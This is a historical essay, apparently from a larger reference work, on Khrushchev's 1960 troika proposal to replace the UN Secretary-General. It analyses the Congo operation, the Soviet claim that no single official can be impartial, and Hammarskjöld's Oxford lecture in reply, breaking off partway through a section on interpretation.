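# The Soviet troika proposal and the claim that no impartial international official exists

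## The UN Secretary-General and the Congo operation of 1960

The troika proposal was a Soviet plan of 1960 to replace the Secretary-General, who heads the staff of the United Nations, with three people, one each to represent the Western, socialist and neutral states. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, put the plan to the General Assembly in September of that year, during a UN military operation in the Congo. He argued that no single official could be impartial between the three groups. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish Secretary-General who was running the operation, answered that a person with convictions can still act neutrally under law that the member states have agreed. The UN never adopted the plan, but Khrushchev's argument also applies to any other official, or any machine, that rival states might use to enforce an agreement between them.

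The two men were arguing about an office whose political powers were fairly new and about a crisis in which the Secretary-General had very little written guidance.

### The office under the Charter

The quarrel of 1960 involved two of the organs in which UN member states take decisions, the General Assembly and the Security Council. In the General Assembly, every member has one vote. The Security Council, which has primary responsibility for peace and security, had eleven members in 1960. Five were permanent and had a veto: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China, whose seat the Nationalist government on Taiwan then held. The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, the permanent staff that serves these organs.

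Chapter XV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, defines the office of Secretary-General in five short articles, numbered 97 to 101. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer", and Article 98 adds any other functions that the main organs entrust to him. Article 99 is the basis for acting on his own initiative, as it allows him to raise with the Security Council any matter that he thinks could threaten international peace. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 leaves the hiring of staff to the Secretary-General, who must look first to "efficiency, competence, and integrity" and then to a wide geographical spread. An official who works under these rules and answers only to the organisation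 is an international civil servant.

Much of this came from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars. Hammarskjöld (1961) traced the inheritance in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave at Oxford while the Soviet campaign against him continued. The League's founding treaty did not specify whether its staff should be international. Sir Maurice Hankey, a British official to whom the Allied powers had offered the top post, drew up a plan for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, who would take turns serving the League's Council. The idea of filling an international office with representatives of particular powers therefore predates both the troika proposal and the international civil service itself. Sir Eric Drummond, who became the League's first Secretary-General, built a single international staff instead,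 and the League's regulations forbade staff to take orders from governments.

Drummond's Secretariat also kept out of politics. Its instructions were to collect the documents, prepare the ground for decisions without suggesting what they should be, and then execute them faithfully. Drummond never addressed the League's Assembly, and in its Council he spoke much as a committee's secretary would. He carried confidential messages between governments in dispute, but in political quarrels he took no action that any party found objectionable. Hammarskjöld attributed this restraint to the British civil service, in which an official could stay out of politics because a government and a parliament stood above him and could always make the political decisions. The model depends on that condition, because if the body above the official cannot decide, he must either decide something himself or let the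 matter drop.

The UN Charter kept the League's rule on independence but dropped its rule on political abstinence. Article 100 repeats the League regulations almost word for word. Four governments, including the Soviet Union, proposed it jointly at the San Francisco conference of 1945, and the conference accepted it unanimously. The League's treaty had no precedent for the power of the UN's organs to give the Secretary-General political tasks, and the right of initiative in Article 99 turned a previously administrative post into a political one. This conception of the office came mainly from the United States, whose planners had at one stage considered having both a President and a Secretary-General before settling on one officer who would combine the two roles.

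Hammarskjöld thought neutrality was hardly a problem when the Secretary-General only administered. It became one when the Security Council or the General Assembly gave him a mandate on a matter that divided the member states. Such mandates often expressed only the minimum on which the members could agree, so he had to decide the rest himself as he carried them out. Hammarskjöld doubted that anyone at San Francisco had foreseen how far the members would go in giving him such mandates. In 1956 they asked him to raise a military force for Egypt, and in 1958 they asked him to send observers to the borders of Lebanon.

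### Choosing a Secretary-General

The UN General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Security Council's recommendation. *Terms of Appointment of the Secretary-General* (1946), which the Assembly approved that January, required a candidate to win seven of the eleven votes in the Council, with all the permanent members concurring, and then a simple majority in the Assembly. The Council should preferably recommend only one candidate, after private discussion and a secret ballot. The first Secretary-General would serve five years and could serve five more.

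Some delegations at the San Francisco conference wanted to exclude the Security Council from choosing the Secretary-General, which would have removed the veto. The conference refused. Hammarskjöld explained that the Council was properly involved because the Secretary-General would have a role in political and security matters, and that the unanimity rule for permanent members logically followed. But the delegates meant the veto to apply only to the appointment. They rejected a three-year term because so short a term might make the Secretary-General less independent. They also rejected a plan to elect deputies by the same procedure, since its opponents argued that such deputies would answer to the bodies that had elected them and not to the Secretary-General. A permanent member can therefore block an appointment but has no vote to remove a sitting Secretary-General.

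In practice the veto favours candidates to whom no great power strongly objects. In March 1953 Lester Pearson of Canada won nine of the eleven votes but failed because the Soviet Union cast the only vote against him. At the end of the month France suggested Hammarskjöld, a Swede about whom the US State Department knew almost nothing, and ten members voted for him, with Nationalist China abstaining. The Soviet Union voted for him then and again in 1957, when the Security Council unanimously recommended him for a second term, but by 1960 it was attacking him.

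The Soviet Union had also boycotted the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway, when it could not remove him. It vetoed a second term for Lie after he supported the UN's military action in Korea in 1950. When the General Assembly extended his term anyway, Soviet officials stopped treating him as the lawful Secretary-General and addressed their letters to "The Secretariat". Lie announced his resignation in 1952.

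Permanent members can still veto appointments. The Council now has fifteen members, and a candidate needs nine votes. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, eleven members favoured Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and four opposed her, according to ABC News in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The Council remained deadlocked because two of the four were permanent members.

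### From independence to the mandate of July 1960

The Congo, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Joseph Kasavubu was President, and Patrice Lumumba was Prime Minister of a government that had taken office a week before independence. On 5 July soldiers began to mutiny in garrisons across the country. According to a United Nations timeline of Hammarskjöld's years in office, they mutinied because the army's Belgian commander refused to start appointing African officers. While Kasavubu and Lumumba were negotiating with the mutineers, Belgium decided to intervene, and did so without the central government's consent. Its stated aim was to protect Belgian civilians.

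On 10 July Belgium sent paratroops to Elisabethville, the capital of Katanga, at the request of Moïse Tshombe, who headed the provincial government. Katanga was the Congo's richest province and the seat of the mining company Union Minière. On 11 July Tshombe declared it independent.

On 12 July Kasavubu and Lumumba, who were still acting together, cabled Hammarskjöld for urgent military assistance, which they said was to protect Congolese territory. They called the arrival of the Belgian troops aggression and blamed Katanga's secession on "colonialist machinations". Hammarskjöld used his power under Article 99 to call the Security Council together on the night of 13 July. He presented the problem differently, telling the members that the lasting remedy was a Congolese security force able to keep order and protect life. UN troops could fill the gap while one was trained, he said, on the understanding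 that Belgium would then withdraw its own troops. The United Nations' *Questions Relating to the Situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*, the chapter on the crisis in the organisation's yearbook for 1960, also records the limits he announced before the vote. The troops would use force only in self-defence and would take no action that made them a party to internal conflicts. He would look first to African states for units and would take none from the permanent members of the Council.

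The Security Council voted on a Tunisian draft resolution in the early hours of 14 July. It first rejected a Soviet attempt to add a condemnation of Belgium's "armed aggression" and a demand for immediate withdrawal, by 7 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. It then adopted the Tunisian text by 8 votes to none. The Soviet Union and the United States both voted in favour, while China, France and the United Kingdom abstained.

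The resolution has three operative paragraphs. In the first, the Council called on Belgium to withdraw its troops from the Congo but set no date. The second contains the mandate for the operation. In it, the Council authorised the Secretary-General "to take the necessary steps, in consultation with the Government", to give the Congolese government such military assistance as might be necessary until the country's own forces were able, "in the opinion of the Government, to meet fully their tasks". In the third, the Council asked him to report back "as appropriate".

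The text does not mention Katanga or the use of force. It requires the Secretary-General to consult "the Government" and leaves "the Government" to judge when the job is done, which presupposes that there is one government and that everyone knows which it is.

### Two readings of one mandate

The force that Hammarskjöld raised became the United Nations Operation in the Congo, known by its French initials, ONUC. Its first soldiers landed in the capital, Leopoldville (now Kinshasa), on 15 July. The force had 3,500 soldiers in the country by 20 July, more than 11,000 by the end of the month, and nearly 20,000 at its largest.

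The Congolese leaders wanted quicker action. On 17 July Kasavubu and Lumumba warned that they would call in the Soviet Union if the Belgian troops had not left within two days. On 22 July the Security Council unanimously urged Belgium to withdraw quickly and asked all states to refrain from anything that might impede the Congolese government's authority or undermine the country's territorial integrity. By early August the Belgians had left everywhere except Katanga and two military bases.

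In Katanga, Tshombe announced that he would resist the entry of UN troops. Hammarskjöld held that he had no authority to enter by force, so he cancelled the deployment and went back to the Council. On 9 August the Council adopted a resolution declaring that the force must enter Katanga and reaffirming that it "will not be a party to or in any way intervene in" any internal conflict. The vote was 9 to none, with France and Italy abstaining, but the nine interpreted the resolution differently. The Soviet and Polish delegates said they understood it to require entry regardless of any obstacle and a halt to action against the Congo's territorial integrity. The British delegate had voted for it on the understanding that ONUC would carry it out with due regard for law and order.

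Hammarskjöld set out his own interpretation in a memorandum of 10 August, which said that ONUC could not help the central government subdue Katanga or help Katanga against the central government. Tshombe let the troops in on those terms two days later. Lumumba rejected the memorandum. In letters of 14 and 15 August he argued that the Council had told the UN to put its resources at his government's disposal, and that the force could therefore be used against the rebels in Katanga. He also wrote that his government had lost confidence in the Secretary-General. When the Council met on 21 August, several members endorsed Hammarskjöld's interpretation, while the Soviet Union and Poland held that it had no legal force unless the Council approved it. The Soviet delegate proposed that a group of state representatives act alongside the Secretary-General in carrying out the Council's decisions, but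 he did not press for a vote because he could see that he would lose.

Lumumba then tried to retake Katanga himself, with Soviet transport aircraft and trucks. The Congolese army got as far as the neighbouring region of South Kasai, which had also broken away, and killed civilians there. Early in September Hammarskjöld asked Belgium about its officers serving with Katanga's forces, and the Soviet Union about the crews of its aircraft. Belgium described the officers as technical assistance. The Soviet delegation replied that he had no right to control Soviet relations with the Congo. Both governments maintained that their help was consistent with the Council's resolutions.

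### The split in the government and the Soviet veto

On 5 September Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba and named Joseph Ileo, the President of the Senate, to form a new government. Lumumba announced that Kasavubu was no longer head of state, and his ministers accused Kasavubu of high treason. ONUC closed the main airports that night and the Leopoldville radio station the next day, steps that became the most disputed of the operation.

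On 7 September the lower house of the Congolese parliament voted 60 to 19 to annul both dismissals. The next day the Senate voted 41 to 2 against Kasavubu's order, with 29 members absent. Kasavubu replied that his decisions did not need the approval of either house. On 13 September a joint session gave Lumumba full powers, in a vote that Hammarskjöld's representative in the Congo described as "somewhat uncertain both as to substance and count". Kasavubu suspended parliament on 14 September, and that evening the army's chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, announced that the army was taking power until the end of the year.

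The Soviet Union and its allies treated Lumumba's government as the only lawful one. Guinea, Indonesia, Morocco, Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) broadly agreed, while Ghana wanted both Lumumba and Kasavubu to keep their posts. The United States and most of its allies supported Kasavubu. The division was clearest when both men claimed the right to name the Congo's delegation to the UN. On 22 November the General Assembly accepted Kasavubu's delegation by 53 votes to 24, with 19 abstentions. The majority included every NATO state in the UN except Canada, most of Latin America and several former French colonies in Africa. The Soviet bloc, India, Ghana, Guinea, Indonesia and Yugoslavia voted against, and Ethiopia, Tunisia, Sudan and Burma abstained. The states outside the two alliances were thus split among all three positions, although the Soviet plan of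 September had treated them as one group with one representative.

In September the rivalry between Kasavubu and Lumumba reached the Security Council, where each had named a delegation to speak for the Congo. Poland moved to seat Lumumba's delegation and got 3 votes, with the other 8 members abstaining. The Soviet Union proposed that ONUC give up the airports and the radio station and that Hammarskjöld remove its commander. This proposal failed by 7 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Ceylon and Tunisia offered a milder draft resolution, urging the Secretary-General to continue carrying out his mandate and barring military aid to the Congo except through the UN. The Soviet Union tried and failed to remove the clause on military aid, which would have stopped its own supplies to Lumumba. In the final vote, on the night of 16 September, 8 members voted in favour and France abstained, but the Soviet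 Union and Poland voted against, and the Soviet veto defeated the resolution.

The United States immediately moved to call an emergency session of the General Assembly under a 1950 procedure for cases in which a veto has blocked the Council. Such a motion cannot be vetoed, and this one passed 8 to 2, with 1 abstention.

The Assembly met from the night of 17 September to the early morning of the 20th. Seventeen Asian and African states, including Ghana and Guinea, sponsored a resolution that asked the Secretary-General to continue "vigorous action" and called on all states to send no arms or soldiers to the Congo unless the UN asked for them. At Ghana's request, the Soviet delegate did not press his amendments. The paragraph on military aid passed by 80 votes to none, with 1 abstention, and the resolution as a whole passed by 70 to none, with 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies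 accounted for nine of the 11 abstentions, and France and South Africa for the other two. Several governments that had just criticised ONUC for failing Lumumba, including Yugoslavia and Indonesia, voted with the United States.

The new mandate was to assist "the Central Government of the Congo", but the Assembly did not specify which claimant that was. Later on 20 September, when its regular session opened, the Assembly admitted the Congo to the United Nations and referred to a committee the question of who should represent the country.

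## The Soviet case that no single official can serve three blocs

Khrushchev put the troika proposal to the General Assembly on 23 September 1960, three days after the Assembly had asked Hammarskjöld to carry on in the Congo. Most of his speech was about disarmament and the end of colonial rule. The passage on the Secretary-General comes late and takes up thirteen paragraphs of the United Nations' *General Assembly Fifteenth Session Official Records*. It starts mildly, with Khrushchev calling the UN useful and necessary because states could settle quarrels there before they became wars. But he objected that some countries had managed to use it to impose their own policy on the rest.

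Khrushchev argued that the Secretariat's everyday work, including its hiring, favoured the West because the Western powers had put forward a Secretary-General acceptable to them. He thought the Congo was the most glaring case. He said Hammarskjöld had condemned the colonialists as a matter of form but had followed their line in practice.

This is a weak complaint about appointments, because a candidate had to be acceptable to Moscow too, and the Soviet Union had voted for Hammarskjöld twice. Khrushchev had a better point about what happens after the appointment. He said the Secretary-General "alone interprets and executes" the decisions of the Security Council and the Assembly, and alone determines the practical work between their meetings. A great power's veto over the appointment gave it no control over how he did this work.

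Khrushchev then turned to disarmament, where far more was at stake than in the Congo. Both the Soviet Union and the NATO countries had proposed that, once states had disarmed, the UN should have an international armed force to use as the Security Council decided. Khrushchev said such a force might be useful, but ONUC had made his government wary. If UN troops could work against the government that had invited them, other states would be slow to agree to a larger UN army, because they would have no guarantee against the same treatment. He therefore wanted to change the Secretariat before disarmament began.

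He was blunter the next day with Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of the United Arab Republic. The Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960), a translation of the Soviet transcript, shows Khrushchev calling the command of the future force "a question of questions". If Hammarskjöld commanded it, he said, the United States would in effect command it, and the Americans might want to send it into the Soviet Union. He said he would rather live under the threat of missiles. The difficulty remains even if one rejects his view of Hammarskjöld. The Soviet Union had just responded to UN troops' actions in Africa by sending its own aircraft, which a great power could not do after giving up its armed forces.

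He proposed replacing the post with a three-member executive, with one member each for the Western, socialist and neutral blocs into which he divided the UN's membership. He told the Assembly that this would provide "a definite guarantee" that the executive would not work to the detriment of any bloc. He did not explain how the three members would make decisions when they disagreed.

### The speech of 3 October

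Ten days later, Khrushchev used his right of reply to answer people who, he said, had misinterpreted or not yet understood the plan. The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records his fullest public defence of it.

He began with the Security Council, where he thought the UN's founders had been wise to give the five great powers a veto because it reflected the world of 1945. At the end of the war, the Soviet Union and Mongolia had been the only socialist states. By his count, more than 1,000 million of the world's 3,000 million people now lived in socialist countries, and more than 1,000 million others lived in the new neutral states of Asia and Africa. Neither group, he argued, had its due place in the Council or the Secretariat. The troika was meant to adapt the executive to these changes, much as the veto had suited conditions in 1945.

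Khrushchev thought it impossible for one person to interpret and execute every decision while bearing in mind the interests of capitalist, socialist and neutral countries. He cited an old saying that "there are not, and never were, any saints on earth", and added that the imperialist countries' vigorous defence of Hammarskjöld showed whose saint he was. A worthier successor would not solve the problem, he argued, because no Secretary-General could be "the impartial representative of three different groups of states".

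He then said that the socialist countries could supply a Secretary-General devoted to peace and the love of mankind, but conceded that he expected the West to distrust such a man and called this "understandable". The West, he argued, therefore could not ask Moscow to believe that a Western candidate would be impartial. This is the most attractive part of the speech because it does not depend on anything Hammarskjöld had done. He was only asking the West to make the same allowance for Soviet suspicion that it would want for its own.

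Khrushchev objected to putting the future international armed force under the Secretary-General's command because each operation would then depend on one man's moral convictions. He asked whether the fate of millions could properly depend on them. "Each of us has his own idea of conscience," he said, and the capitalist world, the communist world and the neutral countries each had their own code of ethics. He argued that there could be no disarmament and no international force until all three blocs had guarantees against the force's misuse.

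He also anticipated the objection that a body of three would be paralysed. He replied that the three would have the task of finding wise decisions, meaning ones that took account of all three blocs. He argued that the UN would lose little by giving up one-sided decisions, because the imperialist powers were no longer strong enough to impose them by force. He warned that if the Council and the Secretariat settled questions to the detriment of the socialist or neutral states, it would be natural for those states to refuse to recognise the decisions and to rely on their own strength.

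### Three claims in one argument

Khrushchev was making a speech and did not set his reasoning out in order. With the steps that he took for granted filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. The Secretary-General interprets and carries out the decisions of the Security Council and the General Assembly, and between their meetings he does so alone.
2. Those decisions leave him discretion, meaning choices that the text of his mandate does not settle.
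3. The member states form three blocs whose interests conflict over those choices.
4. Nobody is free of loyalties, and an official's loyalties sway his official acts.
5. Rival blocs can never all be confident that one official is impartial, even if he is.
6. The blocs have different ethics and share no standard by which they could call one of his choices impartial.
7. Once he commands an international armed force, a partial choice can cost a state its government or its independence.
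8. So no bloc can safely leave these choices to a single official.

The first three premises describe the job, and the seventh describes what is at stake. Premises 4, 5 and 6, here called the motive claim, the trust claim and the standards claim, are separate reasons for the conclusion. Khrushchev did not separate or name them, but the distinction is useful because the claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

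Khrushchev expressed the motive claim in his remark about saints. The absence of saints does little to establish the claim, because officials' loyalties must also affect what they do in office enough to matter. For evidence of that, Khrushchev relied on the Congo. He also cited the Western states' defence of Hammarskjöld, but this shows only that they were content with the results. They might have been content because Hammarskjöld favoured them, or because the mandate they had voted for suited them.

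The trust claim would hold even if an official were perfectly fair. If Hammarskjöld had been, Soviet leaders still could not have seen into his mind. They knew that he came from a capitalist country, and misjudging him could have been very dangerous once they had disarmed. Khrushchev's concession about a socialist candidate supports the trust claim but not the motive claim, because he was describing what the West would believe about a good man.

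The standards claim applies even to an official who has no loyalties and whom everyone trusts. He must still decide, for example, whether to close an airport during a struggle between two men who each claim to head the government. If the blocs really have three codes of ethics with nothing in common, no decision will count as impartial for all of them, however honestly he makes it.

This is also the claim that Khrushchev supported least. He asserted that there were three codes of ethics but gave no example of a case in which they would lead to different decisions. Earlier in the same speech he had accused Hammarskjöld of violating "the elementary principles of justice" and of lawless conduct against a legitimate government, which assumes a standard that his audience shares. Khrushchev could have said that he was judging by socialist standards alone, but that would have given the neutral states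 no reason to agree with him. Hammarskjöld later replied that the law agreed by the member states supplies a common standard, and Khrushchev's own accusations partly depend on there being one.

### Why three?

If all seven premises are true, a bloc takes a risk whenever it leaves choices to one official, but three officials would not necessarily be better.

The blocs could leave the official less to decide, for instance by writing more detailed mandates. Nasser hinted at this when Khrushchev sounded him out about the plan. He said that a Secretary-General's conduct depended on the authority the Security Council had granted him and on the people who carried out the decisions. Soldiers from the United Arab Republic had refused to fire on Congolese troops when the UN command ordered them to seize the airfield at Leopoldville. Nasser agreed that the UN was acting against Lumumba, and thought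 that its personnel had mostly favoured the West. But the problems he described lay in the mandate and the staff, and the member states could have changed both while keeping a single Secretary-General.

Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, proposed a different remedy on 23 September, in the speech just before Khrushchev's. According to the United Nations record, he too said that the UN had failed the lawful government of the Congo, but he thought it "entirely wrong" to blame any senior official. He wanted the UN to hand its Congo operation to the independent African states, under a united African command responsible to the Security Council.

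So Khrushchev must also assume that three representatives would protect every bloc better than one official can, and that the drawbacks would be acceptable. Whether this is true depends mostly on how the three make decisions, which he did not discuss in either speech.

If two members could outvote the third, the bloc in the minority would have no guarantee. The West would have had good reason to expect to be outvoted. Khrushchev told Nasser that the Americans had lost their obedient majority in the UN and that the majority now belonged to the Asian, African and socialist countries.

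If each member could block the others, each bloc would have a real guarantee against UN action, but not against the UN's failure to act. Khrushchev seems to have wanted more than that. He told the Assembly on 3 October that if the Secretariat and the Council had been differently constituted, UN troops would have thrown the colonialists out of the Congo. It is hard to imagine a Western member with a veto agreeing to use force against Belgium. One body could not have delivered both the promised bolder operation in the Congo, which makes sense under majority rule, and the promised guarantee for each bloc, which makes sense under a veto.

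On balance, Khrushchev's words point to the veto. He praised the rule that the great powers must concur in the Security Council, and he spoke of guarantees for all three groups. When Nasser complained about the conduct of UN forces in Egypt, Khrushchev replied that socialist and neutral members sitting alongside Hammarskjöld "would never have allowed such a situation". This describes a power to block, although he did not say whether one member could use it alone.

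His answer on paralysis also makes more sense if each member has a veto. Taken literally, it requires each of three partisans to weigh the interests of all three blocs, which he had just said no one man could do. With a veto they would not have to be fair-minded, because each would need the consent of the other two to get anything done. Replacing the impartial official with a bargain is a respectable idea, but it answers the charge of paralysis only if the three can usually agree, since any one of them could stop everything.

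His other answer, that nobody could impose one-sided decisions anyway, holds only for strong states. His complaint about the Congo was that the UN had imposed such a decision there. Unlike Nasser after the 1956 war, Lumumba had no battalion to send in response. Nasser said the UN command in Sinai had refused to let Egyptian aircraft use an airfield there, but gave way when Egypt sent a battalion.

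The division into three blocs is also doubtful. The neutral states had no single interest for one official to represent, as their split over the Congo's delegation in November confirmed, and some states did not clearly belong to any bloc. King Hussein of Jordan, who spoke straight after Khrushchev on 3 October, called the plan a barely concealed effort to destroy the UN. According to the United Nations record, he rejected communism, rejected neutralism for his own country and sided with the free world. But Jordan belonged to none of the Western military alliances, so it is unclear which of the three officials would have represented it.

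Even a neutral member chosen by the neutral states themselves would have aroused suspicion. In a good-humoured talk with Nasser's party, Khrushchev said he would happily vote for a trio of Hammarskjöld, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and Nasser's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi. Fawzi answered that the imperialist states would never accept Gromyko and himself, because they knew the two were old friends and allies. His objection pointed to a real problem, because under majority rule the neutral member would often have the deciding vote, and the West could distrust him for the same reasons that Moscow distrusted Hammarskjöld.

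### "No neutral men"

Khrushchev's argument from the West's distrust of a socialist Secretary-General has a gap. It covers a Secretary-General from the socialist camp and one from the Western camp, but not one from a neutral country, and Hammarskjöld was Swedish. In his speech of 23 September, Khrushchev had listed Sweden among the "neutral capitalist States" with which the socialist countries had good relations. On 3 October he said that a representative of the Western powers occupied the post. To believe both, he had to hold that a citizen of a neutral country can still be a partisan.

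In April 1961 Khrushchev gave an interview to Walter Lippmann, an American newspaper columnist, who reported him as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". According to Time, the two spent eight hours together at Khrushchev's villa on the Black Sea, and it was Lippmann's second private audience with him in three years. *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961), an editorial in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, places the interview at Sochi on 10 April.

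The phrase is remembered largely because Hammarskjöld opened his Oxford lecture with it on 30 May. He placed the interview in Moscow, apparently by mistake. His footnote cites the *New York Herald Tribune* of 17 April 1961, pages 1 and 2. The UN's press release of the lecture omitted the footnotes, but they reached print because Hammarskjöld considered them essential to the text, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Dag Hammarskjöld’s 1961 Oxford lecture*. The words therefore come from an American journalist's English report of a private conversation. They fit what Khrushchev had told the Assembly about saints, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they are less authoritative than a Soviet text would be.

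Lippmann concluded that, in the Soviet view, there could be "no such thing as an impartial civil servant in this deeply divided world". This goes further than saying that there are no neutral men, because it assumes that a person who has sympathies cannot keep them out of his work. Hammarskjöld later attacked that assumption. He left open whether Lippmann had summed up the Soviet position correctly, and remarked that non-communists often held the same attitude.

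When Khrushchev spoke of guarantees in the autumn of 1960, he only implied a veto. By the following spring, Western writers were describing it as an explicit Soviet demand. In the passage that The Press quoted, Lippmann wrote that international co-operation would be possible only if the Soviet Union had a veto "in the administration as well as in the policy-making". By then the Soviet Union had already applied the idea in the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban. It had withdrawn its consent to a single neutral administrator and was demanding three, each of whom, the newspaper reported, could veto the control commission's operations.

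### Principle and tactics

Many people at the time thought the whole argument was a manoeuvre. The declassified Soviet records contain some evidence for that view and some against it.

Khrushchev blamed the structure of the post both in public and in private, and was if anything more consistent about it in private. He told Nasser that he was not speaking out against Hammarskjöld personally. Hammarskjöld was "far from being the worst possible candidate", he said, and the Soviet government would not object if the West chose him as its member of the three, which fits a belief that the fault lay in the system. But nine days later he told the Assembly that he could place no confidence in Hammarskjöld, who ought to find the courage to resign.

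In *Dictated by Cde. N. S. Khrushchev on 10 October 1960*, a message to the Presidium, the Soviet party's ruling body, Khrushchev (1960) praised a speech by Sékou Touré, the president of Guinea, but regretted that it was vague about the Secretary-General. He supposed that Tito, Nkrumah and Nehru, the leaders of Yugoslavia, Ghana and India, had put pressure on Touré, or that Touré did not want to look like a follower of the communists. He said the issue was "not the main thing" at this stage because no definite decision on it was in prospect.

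So within three weeks of proposing the plan, Khrushchev did not expect to win it soon, and he knew that the neutral leaders were keeping their distance, even though it offered their governments a third of the executive. India's prime minister, Nehru, may have been harsher in private. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Waldorf Towers, New York, September 26, 1960* (1960) records a meeting between Nehru and President Eisenhower in which one of them, apparently Nehru, called the triumvirate "wholly impracticable".

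Khrushchev continued to press his case on 18 February 1961, days after the world learned of Lumumba's murder, when he dictated guidance for a letter to Asian and African governments. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (Khrushchev, 1961), he declared that Hammarskjöld had killed Lumumba, because whoever allowed the killing was a murderer. But he also said that under the existing structure anyone in the post would be "a stooge of the colonial and imperial powers". He added that the Soviet Union did not want the socialist camp to dominate the UN and would not yield even if others failed to understand its position. He ended by asking for a diplomatic text without insults, so that nobody would have grounds to refuse it.

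Parts of the dictation are draft wording for the letter, and at one point Khrushchev addresses an unnamed "Mr." directly, so its similarity to what he said on the podium may not show that he held the same view in private. His denial that he wanted any advantage may be one of those parts. If so, it shows what he wanted neutral governments to hear. The talk with Nasser has the same weakness, since he was trying to win Nasser over. Of the three records, only the October message was addressed solely to colleagues, and in it he discussed the plan's prospects, not whether it was right.

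By the spring, American officials leaned towards the tactical reading. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Geneva talks quotes an April 1961 memorandum by John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, who thought that the Soviet negotiators intended "to avoid a prompt conclusion of a Test Ban Agreement". A demand that the other side was bound to refuse would serve that purpose. Lippmann's impression was slightly different. He wrote that Khrushchev "thinks more like Richelieu and Metternich than like Woodrow Wilson", a line quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Laos* after his visit. Richelieu and Metternich were statesmen of the balance of power, while Wilson was the American president who championed the League of Nations. A balance-of-power politician could sincerely believe that an international office is always a prize for one power or another, and also use that belief to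 delay a treaty.

This mixture seems the most likely explanation. The Congo did give Khrushchev a reason to fear a UN army, and as late as June 1961 he told Kennedy in Vienna that the Congo had confirmed the need for the troika. But he was more flexible than he sounded, and his government accepted a single Secretary-General again before the end of the year.

Khrushchev's sincerity does not affect the truth of the motive claim, which is about officials, or the standards claim, which is about ethics. It matters more to the trust claim, which is partly about the state of mind of the government making it. A government that gains something by withholding its confidence can always say it has none, and outsiders have no good way to check. Soviet declarations of distrust are therefore rather poor evidence that rivals cannot trust one official. Khrushchev's concession is better evidence, because it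 concerned how the Western powers would respond to a socialist Secretary-General, and few people in the hall can have thought he was wrong.

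## Hammarskjöld's case that people with loyalties can act neutrally

Hammarskjöld first answered the Soviet plan in the General Assembly on 26 September 1960, and did so again on 3 October, a few hours after Khrushchev had told him to find the courage to resign. His main point was that in this quarrel "the man does not count, the institution does," as Hammarskjöld (1960) put it in the October speech, which a Swedish archive publishes as *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov*.

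He concluded from this that a chief executive should resign if he weakens the executive, but stay if it cannot survive without him. He granted that the Soviet refusal to work with him looked like a strong reason to resign. But Moscow had also made clear that it would not elect a successor and would insist on the troika. He was convinced that no effective executive could exist on those terms, so his resignation would leave the UN without one.

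He argued that the weaker states would be the losers, because they needed the UN to protect them and the Soviet Union and the other big powers did not. He said he would serve out his term for as long as the weaker states wanted him, and he invited the countries that had become independent in the previous fifteen years to speak for themselves. The delegates gave him an ovation.

This is a good argument against resigning, but it does little to show that an official can be impartial. Khrushchev also blamed the institution. A strong executive does not protect a small state if it sides with that state's enemies, as Khrushchev accused ONUC of doing. Hammarskjöld also said he was staying on "in the interests of all those other nations", from which a Soviet listener could conclude that he represented a bloc after all. He probably meant that weak states gain most when somebody applies the common rules,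 so serving them is much the same as serving the rules. But he still had to explain how an official with views of his own could apply those rules fairly.

### The Oxford lecture

He tried to do so on 30 May 1961 in Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre, where the university had just made him an honorary doctor of civil law. Oscar Schachter, an American lawyer in the Secretariat, wrote most of the text. In *Oscar Schachter* (1985), an interview for the UN's oral history programme, Schachter recalled spending about three months on the draft and said that Hammarskjöld had changed surprisingly little. He credited Hammarskjöld with the ideas about the civil service and himself with the argument that the principles of the Charter could guide an official's decisions. Hammarskjöld alone wrote the last paragraph, a reply to Western critics.

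Schachter also remembered the lecture as a personal defence. In a later essay, quoted in a foreword to Hammarskjöld's text, he wrote that the charge of bias had deeply affected Hammarskjöld, who took it as an attack on his integrity. That may partly explain why a lecture mostly about law ends with a discussion of character.

### Two meanings of neutrality

Hammarskjöld thought critics were using "neutrality" for two different demands. One was that an international official should never take a stand on a political issue. The other was that national interests, group interests and ideologies should not influence him, even when his job forces him to take a stand.

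The League of Nations had little need to separate these demands, because its Secretariat kept out of political controversy and could meet both. At the UN they conflict, because the Secretary-General cannot abstain from politics while carrying out a political task given by the Security Council or the Assembly. Hammarskjöld therefore rejected abstention as contrary to the Charter, which allows the organs to assign such tasks to the Secretary-General. He accepted freedom from outside influence as an obligation as basic to the UN as it had been to the League.

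The distinction answers some of the criticism of ONUC. A decision to close an airport is not partial merely because it hurts one side in a civil conflict, since we also need to know why the official made it. But the standard Hammarskjöld kept is harder for outsiders to check than the one he gave up, because anyone can see whether an official has taken a stand, while hardly anyone can see what influenced him.

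He also described a more careful critic, who accepts that the Secretary-General must carry out political tasks but doubts that anyone can be personally neutral while doing so. Such a critic would want special constitutional controls on the officials, either inside the Secretariat or in an outside body. The troika fits this description, although Hammarskjöld did not name it there.

### Why the official cannot hand the choice back

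Even the League had not managed to separate carrying out decisions from interpreting them. Hammarskjöld quoted Noblemaire, a delegate who told the League's Assembly in 1921 that interpretation was the Secretariat's job. Noblemaire asked only that the Secretariat interpret as little as possible and never replace the members' interpretation with its own.

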